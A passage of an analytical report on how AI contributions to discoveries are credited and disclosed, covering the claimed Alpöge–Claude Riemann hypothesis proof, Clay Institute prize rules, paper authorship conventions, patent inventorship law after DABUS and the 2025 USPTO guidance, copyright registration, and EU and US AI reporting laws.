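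Provenance can help people understand a proof even when it doesn't make them more confident in it. Alpöge's four pages explain where the approach came from, which readers couldn't learn from 17 million lines of uncommented code. His exchanges with Claude and the approaches they abandoned might show other mathematicians why the argument is structured as it is, but neither is public.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

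The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute wrote that it had devised the prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, and that their principles still hold because they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Press reports took the remark about human understanding to mean that formal checking alone does not meet the rules, though the institute did not put it so directly.

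The rules support the press's reading. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which date from September 2018, a solution must pass three tests before the institute will consider it:

1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, has published it.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. The global mathematics community has generally accepted it.

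If the Clay Mathematics Institute then decides to examine the proof closely, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. Researchers can't speed this up by sending in their work, because the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* prohibit it. Nobody has yet published the proof in a refereed journal, so the institute couldn't award the prize before December 2028.

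Lean verification could still conceivably lead the institute to accept an unusual form of publication. The institute may relax its conditions for a qualifying outlet if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and the checks on Alpöge's proof are excellent evidence of that. The two-year wait and the need for general acceptance would remain.

Under the rules, provenance can also affect who receives the prize money. The institute must pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to" it, and may include the earlier author in the award. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may decline to award the prize. Alpöge's note has a timeline that begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the institute might have to consider how much the proof depends on a rival company's AI system. The rules allow a prize to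 be divided among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs", but do not mention AI systems.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note. In it, Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new and surprising, and then finding the right situation in number theory to try the same combination. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

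His main example concerns an older method that Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The method uses polynomials that equal zero many times at the same point, a property called multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so the plan was to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over prime numbers of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

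On the Agents4Science checklist, Alpöge might have marked the hypothesis B or C and the proof C or D. His account is much more specific than a tool credit in a CVE record, and it distinguishes the person who chose the direction from the system that did most of the later work.

Alpöge's account is also the only one, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Anthropic published the researcher's prompts for its attack on AES, but Alpöge has not published a comparable record. The passages Mowshowitz quotes refer to "Claude" without giving a version. Anyone with enough computing power can verify the theorem, but readers have to trust Alpöge about how he and Claude found it.

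Alpöge has reasons both to understate and to overstate the AI's role. He gives up personal glory for proving the Riemann hypothesis by praising a machine. But his employer, Anthropic, sells that machine, and he made the announcement the day after the company's stock-market debut. Maier reports that Alpöge addressed the timing in his note and called the cynical interpretation false.

The division of work between person and machine matters most to people judging what AI can do. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s. News that a number theorist and an AI system had proved it together would mean something different if the system had needed that particular number theorist to point it at the right analogy. Unlike Lean, a log of the work could help show whether it did.

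An earlier result better shows what such a record might contain. In August, according to Anthropic, an unreleased research version of Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated checks to 60 subordinate agents. The people supervising it did little more than offer encouragement, such as telling it to "believe in itself". The number of failures is especially informative because companies usually announce only what worked.

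### Who signs the paper

Descriptions of the Riemann proof already differ on who found it. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on "his" achievement without mentioning Claude. Rubinstein refers to the "Alpöge/Claude" proof, and Mowshowitz's headline puts Claude first. The Clay Mathematics Institute reported Alpöge's announcement that a proof "had been found", which does not specify who found it.

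Companies and mathematicians have adopted several conventions for the author line:

| Convention | Example | Who answers questions | What the author line shows about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company signs | OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem | The company, through whomever it chooses | Nothing directly |
| The model signs | Anthropic, which lists Claude as author | Nobody on the author line | That AI made the discovery |
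| A person signs for the model | A physics paper with an OpenAI employee "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2 | The employee, at least in principle | That AI contributed |
| Only people sign | The Leiden Declaration | The human authors | Nothing, so readers need an AI-use statement |

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended the company's convention in May, after a blogger named the employees who had prompted the model and checked its proof of the unit distance result. He objected that the whole company had achieved it. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports his view that people shouldn't single out those "at the end of the funnel". Crediting the whole company is fair to the many employees who built the model, but it leaves a mathematician who finds a missing citation with no named author to write to, and it gives no personal credit to the two or three people who best understand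 the work.

Naming the model gives the clearest signal to people tracking AI's abilities, but it also amounts to advertising, a complaint Linux developers made about their own tag. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that authors should normally describe AI use by function, such as searching for counterexamples, repairing a proof or formalising it, without promoting a particular product. That would suit a paper's readers but make it harder for others to compare models.

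The compromise can become awkward, as it did with the physics paper from February. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe how four theoretical physicists listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author on ChatGPT's behalf. Weil can consent to publication, as most publishers require of an author, but the arrangement makes him responsible for ChatGPT's contribution, and his employer stands to gain from the publicity.

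The usual reason for reserving authorship for people is that an author must answer for the work. Once six kernels have accepted a proof, little doubt remains about its correctness, but human authors still have to explain the argument, correct the citations and give an honest account of how the work was done. These are good reasons to name somebody responsible, but they don't establish that this person made the discovery. That claim is hard to maintain when the person's main contribution was encouragement. Listing "responsible for the work" separately from "found by" would record both facts. The Declaration gives both credit and responsibility to humans, so it doesn't allow for this separation.

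Guo would instead judge a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Authors would gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, because the credit would be the same either way. But evaluators would have to know what the standard tools could do when the author did the work, and that changes within months, so a lemma that counted in spring might not count by autumn.

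In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematics should move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and that universities should rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring. If jobs depended less on who proved what, mathematicians would have less to lose by admitting that AI proved a result. But changing how universities hire would take much longer than adding a sentence to a paper to disclose AI use, and today's young mathematicians still need jobs under the current system.

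### How earlier human work disappears

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom protested that this misrepresented the result. The site marked a problem "open" if Bloom personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

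Finding forgotten papers is useful, and GPT-5 did it well. But the announcement gave the model credit that belonged to the mathematicians who wrote those papers. In this case the correction was easy because GPT-5 had returned references. A statement that "the model searched the literature and found these papers" would have prevented the dispute.

Tracing an idea is much harder when a model absorbed it in training and then reproduced it without a reference. The prompts and the model's version wouldn't show where the idea came from, and the people who ran the model may believe it is new. A provenance record like the one Cwik and others propose doesn't solve this problem by itself. Somebody has to search the literature after the model has finished, which is why the Declaration treats attribution as a duty separate from declaring tools.

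OpenAI's recent mathematics has met complaints of this kind. An exchange on Silicon Reckoner includes an allegation that the company's paper "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science" failed to cite a relevant work in the first problem it treats. The missing work isn't identified, so the allegation proves little on its own. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that OpenAI also started an argument about credit in September by announcing that an AI model had helped it solve another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

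After OpenAI published a batch of results in October 2026, Tao set up a public repository where mathematicians could annotate and revise the write-ups. Torres lists incomplete citations and unclear proofs among the faults the repository addresses. The volunteers are doing work that the Declaration assigns to authors, but no rule required OpenAI to do it before publishing.

Gaps like these carry over into later papers. Alpöge's timeline starts from one of OpenAI's October results. If OpenAI's write-up of that result omitted a human source, a later paper on the Riemann proof that cites the result correctly will omit the source too, through no fault of its author.

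Bachman argues that much of this loss would happen even with perfect citations, because mathematicians cite the works they use directly, not the works behind those. As AI-generated proofs multiply, more of their citations will point to other AI-generated proofs, and the human results underneath will be more steps removed from new work. Bachman thinks the working group's recommendations don't address this, and that the loss of credit may be a necessary trade-off for faster progress. In Bachman's view, the group is protecting the culture of mathematics more than its values, and would do better to invent new ways of recognising human contributions.

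Bachman is right that no rule about direct citations can prevent this dilution. It has always happened in human mathematics, and few people object that a modern paper on prime numbers doesn't cite Euclid. But AI makes it happen faster. Someone who proved a theorem two years ago and is applying for jobs now could be several steps back in the chain of citations before a hiring committee meets. The Declaration's attribution duty would at least protect that person's first citation, which Bachman also considers essential.

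Formal proofs might make the deeper layers easier to trace, since software can list every declaration on which a theorem depends. But for the Riemann proof, this list is of limited use to historians. The original library relies directly only on Mathlib and contains its own formal versions of whatever else it needed from number theory, so the list leads to code with no comments to show whose ideas it expresses.

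Rubinstein's guide fills part of that gap with a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses. Rubinstein had included the census by 22 November, two days after the announcement, in a draft written with the help of AI tools. Anthropic had the same tools, as well as the 250,000-page prose version and the proof's author, so a rule requiring such a census on the day of an announcement would have been a small burden on the company.

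## Patents, where only a human can be named as inventor

In patent law, crediting an AI system as the inventor can determine whether anyone owns the discovery. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. Nearly every court and patent office that has considered whether an AI system can be an inventor requires a human one. A company that credits its AI system with an invention may lose the patent, but if it doesn't mention the system, it rarely has to discuss it unless somebody sues.

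### What a patent reveals

Governments grant patents in exchange for publication, an arrangement described in the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law as the "fundamental quid pro quo" of the system. The description that the applicant must publish is called the patent disclosure. In the United States, it must show that the inventor possessed the invention and enable a skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation. For a new drug, that means giving the molecule's structure, a way to synthesise it and a credible use.

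The applicant doesn't have to explain how anyone found the molecule. According to Kangxin's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, even companies devoted exclusively to AI drug discovery usually leave out the AI methods that first identified their compounds, so researchers studying these patents couldn't simply search the applications for evidence of AI. Under the US Patent Act's section on obviousness, "the manner in which the invention was made" cannot count against a patent, so an accidental discovery can get the same protection as one that took ten years of work.

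Someone monitoring AI capabilities therefore learns even less from a patent than from a CVE record, which at least has an optional credit for tools.

Companies also withhold some of the information that patent law requires. US applicants are supposed to describe the best way they know to carry out the invention, but since 2011 courts have been unable to invalidate a patent for omitting it. Life sciences companies commonly patent the end product and keep the best production method as a trade secret, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Risk of Pervasive Trade Secret Practices Within the Life Sciences* (2022).

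### Conception, the test for an inventor

US courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." The idea has to be so clear that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough, and neither is reducing someone else's idea to practice, which means building or testing it.

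The AZT case shows how the test works between people. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using AZT, an old compound, against HIV, and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health tested it and found that it worked in human cells. In 1994 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, held for most of the disputed patents that only the company's scientists were inventors, because they had the complete idea before the tests.

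If a person had proposed AZT and an AI system had run the tests, the person would plainly be the inventor. By the same reasoning, an AI system that proposes a compound for a person to test would be the inventor, but the law does not allow an AI system to be one.

### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested that limit by applying for patents around the world, from 2018, on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor and insisted that no human had invented either one.

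| Where | Outcome | What the judges added |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Federal Circuit rejected DABUS in August 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 | They did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court rejected DABUS in December 2023, and held that owning a machine gives no right to patent its inventions | The result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and DABUS a sophisticated tool |
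| European Patent Office | The Legal Board of Appeal rejected DABUS in December 2021, because an inventor must have legal capacity | It knew of no case law that would stop a device's user or owner from naming themselves |
| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice rejected DABUS as inventor in June 2024, but accepted Thaler with a mention of DABUS | The mention has no legal effect |

South Africa did grant Thaler a patent in 2021, but its office does not examine whether an application deserves one.

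The British and European remarks were in effect advice to describe the machine as a tool, which Thaler refused to do. An applicant who describes the same invention this way has a good chance of success, and the office will rarely look further. Under its own rules, the European Patent Office does not verify whether the designated inventor is the right one.

The German ruling comes closest to letting an applicant give the AI credit. Thaler proposed several ways of naming the inventor, and the court accepted the one that named Thaler, "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". The judges held that an applicant can and must name a person even when an AI system found the solution, and that the extra words were no reason to refuse the application. They rejected a version that named Thaler on the form but added a statement to the description that an AI had created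 the invention. German applicants can therefore credit an AI system beside a human inventor, if the wording makes clear that the human is the inventor.

Applicants lose nothing by mentioning the AI system at the German patent office, so they have one less reason to leave it out. But because the mention has no legal effect, nobody has to include it or check it.

The judges set a low bar for the person, who need only have made a contribution that significantly influenced the overall result. They relied on the view that no existing system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. That is probably still true if "preparation" includes setting a goal and paying for the computing. It is less convincing for a system at King's level 4, which chooses its own subsidiary questions while people set only broad aims.

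China and Japan also require a human inventor. China's patent office bars applicants from naming an AI system as inventor, and the rules define an inventor as someone who made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. The office's December 2024 guidance on AI-related applications distinguishes inventions that people made with AI's help from those that AI generated without a substantial human contribution. Applicants have no one to name as inventor for the second kind. In January 2025, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court upheld the rejection of a DABUS application. It held that current law grants patents only for inventions by natural persons, and left any change to the legislature.

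### What the US office changed in November 2025

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first addressed human inventors who use AI in the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), published that February. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about whether several people were joint inventors. Under the Pannu factors, each person must:

1. have played a significant part in conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
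2. have added something of real substance when compared with the whole invention;
3. have done more than tell the real inventors what people in the field already knew.

In 2024 the office applied these factors to a person working with an AI system, almost as if the system were a colleague. A person had to have contributed significantly to each of the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers.

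The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, withdraws the earlier guidance entirely. The same test now applies whether or not the inventor used AI. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas", but holds that they remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. If one person worked with AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention. If several people did, examiners use the Pannu factors to decide which of them are joint inventors and ignore the AI system.

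U.S. patent examiners must reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. If a foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the U.S. version must list only the person, even if the other country were to allow joint credit.

The USPTO announced the change in *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) and said the change carries out an executive order telling agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies. The office also repeated that it presumes the named inventors are the actual inventors.

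The new approach is simpler, but it may not be more lenient. In 2024 a person could qualify as an inventor by contributing a significant part of an invention while the AI system supplied the rest. Now a person working alone with AI must have known "all the limitations of the claimed invention", including the parts that came from the model. This requirement is easy to meet if learning an idea from a model and understanding it counts as conceiving it, but very hard otherwise. The office supports the more lenient reading with old cases in which courts allowed inventors to draw on books, conversations and other people's help.

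The comparison with books holds only in part. An inventor may use chemistry learned from a book to design a new molecule. But if the book described that molecule, nobody could patent it afterwards, because it would no longer be new. A model's private output doesn't count as a publication, so a molecule it describes remains patentable even though the person learned of it in the same way. No earlier case involved a source that could supply the entire invention without being either an inventor or a publication.

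The US patent office's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and as of November 2026 judges had not yet taken a position on it, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which reported on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody.

### Whether an applicant must ever mention AI

US patent applicants have no general duty to tell the USPTO that they used AI. The office's separate April 2024 notice, *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice*, states this for both inventing and drafting the application. A law firm's page, *AI-Assisted Inventions in 2026*, states that the same is true under the new guidance.

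The exception is AI use that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent. Inventors, their lawyers and others substantively involved in an application owe the office a duty of candour, which includes disclosing any information they know to be material. In April 2024 the office explained that this applies to AI use. One example was evidence that an AI system had made the contribution that a person claimed as their own. Another was the use of drafting software to add alternative versions of the invention that no inventor thought of and that the applicant then tries to patent. If it is doubtful whether any person contributed enough, the prompts and outputs themselves may be material.

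The November 2025 guidance doesn't mention the duty of candour, but it didn't withdraw the April notice, and the duty comes from a regulation that the guidance could not repeal. What counts as material has presumably shifted from evidence that the person's contribution was insignificant to evidence that the person never conceived the invention. Akopyan (2026) argues in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* that the information an AI interaction reveals to the applicant triggers the duty, not the use of AI. If a chatbot turns up an old paper that describes the same molecule, the applicant must send the paper to the patent office, but has no reason to say that the chatbot found it.

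Examiners can also request information about inventorship. In its withdrawn guidance, the USPTO noted that the threshold for such requests is much lower than for the duty of candour. An examiner with a reasonable basis for doubting that the named inventors contributed enough could demand details. Examiners still have that power, but they will rarely have a basis for doubt if they see only a structure, a recipe and some test results.

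The exception produces very few AI-use statements. Applicants who believe that their chemist conceived the molecule have nothing to report. Those who know that no person conceived it would have to report a fact that defeats their claim, so it would make more sense to drop the claim. The office expected in 2024 that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship.

### One chemist and 1,000 compounds

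Suppose a drug company asks a model for molecules that block an enzyme. The model proposes 1,000. A chemist picks one, has it made and tests it, and it works. The company wants to patent the molecule and name the chemist as the inventor.

Under the 2024 guidance, each thing the chemist did would need a separate look:

| What the chemist did | How the 2024 guidance applied |
|---|---|
| Asked for molecules that block the enzyme | Presenting a problem is not enough, although constructing a prompt to elicit a particular solution could be |
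| Recognised 417 as promising | Merely appreciating the output does not necessarily make someone an inventor, especially when its value is apparent to any skilled person |
| Made and tested it | Not enough alone, but in some cases a successful experiment could show a significant contribution |
| Changed the molecule before testing | A significant contribution to the output could make the chemist an inventor |
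| Supervised the model | Owning or overseeing an AI system is not enough |

The chemist's best argument would have been the experiment. In unpredictable fields, courts sometimes hold that nobody has conceived a compound until an experiment succeeds, because until then the inventor can only hope it will work. Drug chemistry is often unpredictable, and 417's usefulness wasn't apparent from its structure. Under the guidance, a person who trained a model to solve this specific problem could also be an inventor, so the company might have had to name an engineer.

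Under the 2025 guidance, an examiner would ask whether the chemist had a definite and permanent idea of molecule 417. One answer is yes, once the chemist had chosen the molecule, understood its structure and knew how to make it, regardless of where the idea came from. The other is no, because the chemist began with only a research goal, received a complete molecule and tested it, much as the government scientists tested AZT. The guidance doesn't settle which is right, because calling the model a tool "used by the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention" assumes that a human conceived it.

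In practice, the patent office's presumption that the named inventor is the true inventor decides the question. The application names the chemist and leaves out the other 999 molecules, so the examiner has no reason to reject it. The published patent would look the same whether or not the company was right.

The company still has to decide what to write down:

| Choice | Benefit to the company | Risk |
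|---|---|---|
| State in the application that the model proposed 417 | Nobody can later accuse it of hiding the model's part | The examiner may ask who conceived the molecule, and rivals have an admission to quote |
| Keep a private, dated record, including the rejected molecules | The record can prove that the chemist understood the choice | An opponent can obtain it in a lawsuit and use it if the chemist didn't |
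| Keep only 417 and its test results | An opponent has little evidence to work with | The company may be unable to prove the chemist's part when it needs to |

None of these choices would put the AI's role before the public except the first, and the first has the smallest benefit.

### What a court challenge could expose

Most patents never reach a court, but patents on successful drugs often do, because makers of cheaper copies want to invalidate them. They could demand the prompts, the logs, the list of 1,000 molecules and the internal emails, and question the chemist under oath. They could also quote the patent owner's publicity. An owner that had told investors its AI designed the drug would have to explain why it named a chemist as the inventor.

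The most damaging question would probably be why the chemist chose 417. "The model ranked it first" is a poor answer. The chemist would be in a much stronger position if they could say that the first 40 molecules would break down in the liver, and that 417 avoided this because of a particular group of atoms. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that someone who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has in substance described the invention as the law requires. It adds that organisations tend to keep the successful candidate and throw away the alternatives, which are the evidence for that explanation.

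商傳媒 reports that Nixon Peabody advises companies to keep prompts specific enough to show that the AI was carrying out a person's instructions. The firm's example of a good prompt supplies genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet set conditions. If the prompt instead asked for any possible therapy in all cancer data, the company would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

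Even so, IPWatchdog warns that more records can add proof of activity without adding proof of conception. A prompt may show only what problem the chemist wanted to solve, and the output shows that the model produced something but not that the chemist understood it.

A thin record doesn't necessarily hurt the patent's owner. The challenger has to prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, and it is hard to prove that the chemist didn't conceive the molecule if the files don't show who did. This gives companies an incentive to write little down. But the presumption of validity doesn't help when a buyer or licensee examines the patent, or in a proceeding where the company must itself show who invented what. Courts can also penalize a company for deleting records once a lawsuit is expected.

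An applicant who hides the AI's part could in theory lose more than the claim, because a court can make the whole patent unenforceable if it finds that the applicant deliberately deceived the patent office. The challenger must prove that the office would not have allowed the claim if it had known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive. IPWatchdog considers this less of a worry than it seems, because a thin record isn't evidence of intent. Rivals can still make the accusation cheaply, and defeating it takes time.

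### *Fortress Iron* and the inventor whom nobody can name

The most important US ruling of 2026 on naming inventors, the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, concerned cable railings and did not involve AI. Fortress's owner and an employee designed a pre-assembled railing panel, but its cables twisted when workers tightened them. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm suggested the solution, but the patents did not name them as inventors. When this emerged in a lawsuit, Fortress found one of the two and added him, but the other had changed jobs in 2016 and left no contact details.

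US law lets a court correct a patent's list of inventors after notice to everyone concerned and a hearing. The judges ruled on 2 April that the missing man was entitled to notice and a hearing, so the court couldn't correct the list, and that a patent is invalid if its list contains an error that can't be corrected. The company lost two patents although everyone agreed on who had invented the panel.

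Lawyers quickly applied this to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) noted that patent owners can't name an AI system as an inventor even if it makes a patentable contribution. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* argued that if courts accepted an AI system as a true joint inventor, the patent would be invalid because the owner would have left out an inventor it can't legally add.

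That argument shows how badly credit and patent law fit together, but a court would probably not reach that result by that reasoning. The judges in *Fortress Iron* relied on a definition of inventors as "individuals", and the same court had already held that an AI system is not an individual, so leaving one off the list of inventors would not be an error. The more serious danger is that the named chemist isn't an inventor either, because the owner would then have to replace the chemist with another person, and no such person exists.

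Nixon Peabody also warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive. 商傳媒 calls this a "poison pill". Suppose the drug company's lawyers used AI to add a claim covering 50 variations on molecule 417 that the chemist had never considered. On this theory, the company could lose its patent on the molecule itself. No court has gone that far, and in 2024 the office told examiners to reject such claims one at a time, but *Fortress Iron* gives challengers a reason to try the argument.

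These risks encourage private provenance records. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document how inventors selected, configured or modified AI-generated designs. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Lawyers Are Shields Protecting Inventions From AI Misuse* suggests writing down human contributions before giving them to an AI tool, partly because of "potential PTO rule changes". Atamewan's *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (2026) argues that buyers should treat uncertain attribution as a separate risk and price AI-assisted inventions accordingly. If they do, owners with good records will get better prices without any mandate. But these records are kept to prove what the human did, so the people who write them have good reason to understate the AI's part.

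### If applicants had to declare it

If every patent application had to state whether AI played a part in the invention, the public would have a dated, searchable list of such inventions. Taken together, the statements would also help examiners judge whether an invention is obvious. A patent requires an invention that would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill, and ordinary skill changes when every laboratory has a model that can propose 1,000 candidates in an afternoon. Examiners can't easily judge what has become routine if applicants never mention the tools they use.

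Companies could respond by keeping inventions secret, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* also expects this of owners who can't get patents. Wright notes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that trade secrecy requires no application, waiting period or publication, lasts as long as the secret does, and avoids the risk that a court will invalidate a patent. It also covers things that patents usually don't, such as training data and knowledge of which approaches failed.

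Whether a company would switch from patents to secrecy depends on what it makes. Suppose a secure patent is worth 100 to its owner, and declaring AI use raises the chance of losing it from 5% to 25%. The patent's expected value falls from 95 to 75. A drug company might value secrecy at only 20, because rivals can analyse a pill as soon as it is on sale, so it will still apply for a patent. A manufacturer whose process never leaves the factory might value secrecy at 80, and would stop patenting. These figures are invented, but they show why the threat to switch is credible for hidden processes and much less so for products that customers can take apart.

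*Is Trade Secret Law the New Patent Law?*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, supports the first half of that conclusion. Trade secrecy may not protect a drug company when others decipher and replicate its AI-assisted process, and investors find published patents easier to value than secrets. AI also makes secrecy less safe in general, because a rival with a similar model may find the same process and patent it. Researchers with similar models found the same Linux bugs on the same day, which left little value in keeping them secret.

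If inventors kept their inventions secret, the public would get neither the inventions nor the statements about AI use. That is a strong argument against making applicants publish prompts and model settings, which competitors could use, but a weaker one against requiring a short statement that a model proposed the compound and a chemist selected it. In the example, nearly all the damage comes from the extra 20 points of risk, which arises because patent law treats the AI's contribution as a reason to doubt the human's. Authors face no such penalty under Resnik and colleagues' arrangement for journals, in which they report what the AI did and keep their authorship.

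### The Copyright Office does ask

The US Copyright Office also requires a human author. Thaler lost on this point too, when a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an AI system could not be the author of a picture. But since March 2023 the office has required people who register a work to declare any AI-generated material in it that is more than trivial, exclude that material from their claim, and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They may not list the AI system as an author, and they do not have to give the model's name or version.

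An applicant who leaves the information out may lose the registration. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the office to refuse it. The owner of an American work normally needs a registration to sue for infringement.

The US Copyright Office often can't tell from a work whether AI was used to make it. It learned from social media that Kris Kashtanova had made the pictures in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with the image generator Midjourney. In February 2023 it replaced the original registration with one covering only the text and the arrangement of text and images. Jason Allen didn't mention Midjourney when applying to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, but the picture had already won a prize at a state fair and become famous as AI art. The office asked Allen to exclude the AI-generated parts and turned down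 the application when Allen refused. Both cases came to light through publicity, and the office probably wouldn't have noticed if an obscure illustrator had done the same.

Declaring AI use is easier to accept in copyright because the applicant usually keeps some protection. Kashtanova lost protection for the individual images but kept it for the story and the layout. By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with protection for the human part. A patent applicant can sometimes keep part of an application too, by dropping the claim to 50 AI-drafted variations. But the chemist can't divide molecule 417 into a human part and a machine part. The patent covers the whole molecule if a person conceived it, and otherwise the company gets nothing.

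The patent office could still copy the method. The Copyright Office relied on its existing power to decide what an application must contain, so it needed no new statute. The patent office could add a question to its application form, with a few graded answers like those on the Agents4Science checklist, and publish the answer with the application. It would also have to adopt Germany's principle, so that the answer alone could neither justify a rejection nor count as an admission in court. In the United States, that protection would probably take an act of Congress. With it, the answer would add little to the applicant's risk, though challengers could still demand the underlying logs, as they can now. A false answer would be an offence under rules that already apply to everything sent to the office.

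## What AI laws oblige developers to report about discoveries

AI laws apply to the companies that build and supply the models, which are often the first to know that a model has found something. As of early December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on advanced models require these companies to report a discovery just because AI made it. They require labels on some AI-generated content and reports about accidents and risks, so they cover a discovery only if it happens to fall under one of those requirements.

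California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces it in full. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The main bill in Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The figure for EU fines comes from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

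| Law or bill | Who must act | Trigger and deadline | Does a discovery count? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that publish their output | AI-generated content, at publication | Only if AI wrote the text about it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Suppliers of the most powerful models, who report to the Commission's AI Office | A serious incident | Not by itself | The same |
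| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, who report to the Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, within 15 days; summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months | Not by itself | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, who report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same incidents, within 72 hours; similar summaries | Not by itself, though the office could add a duty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
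| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same kind of developers, who report to the Department of Commerce | A wider set of incidents, within 72 hours; similar summaries | Not by itself | $1 million per violation per day |

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Under Article 50, a company that supplies an AI system must add a machine-readable mark to the text, images, audio and video the system generates. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Organisations that use AI must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

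Few announcements of AI-made discoveries will need a label under the second duty, because companies normally have staff edit them carefully. According to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count scientific developments open to public debate as matters of public interest. A machine's proof of a famous theorem should qualify. But the publisher doesn't need a label if a person has substantively reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception lapses if AI materially changes the text after the review.

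Both duties also depend on who wrote the text, not who made the discovery. A blog post that Claude writes about a mathematician's proof needs a machine-readable mark and perhaps a label, but a mathematician's unaided write-up of a proof Claude found needs neither. GCVE's `ai_level` field for vulnerability records can similarly mislead readers about AI's role in a discovery.

The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A system built only to design proteins in a laboratory therefore falls entirely outside the Act, but general products such as Claude and GPT do not, even when a chemist uses them. The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. People monitoring AI capabilities would particularly like to know what companies find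 at that stage.

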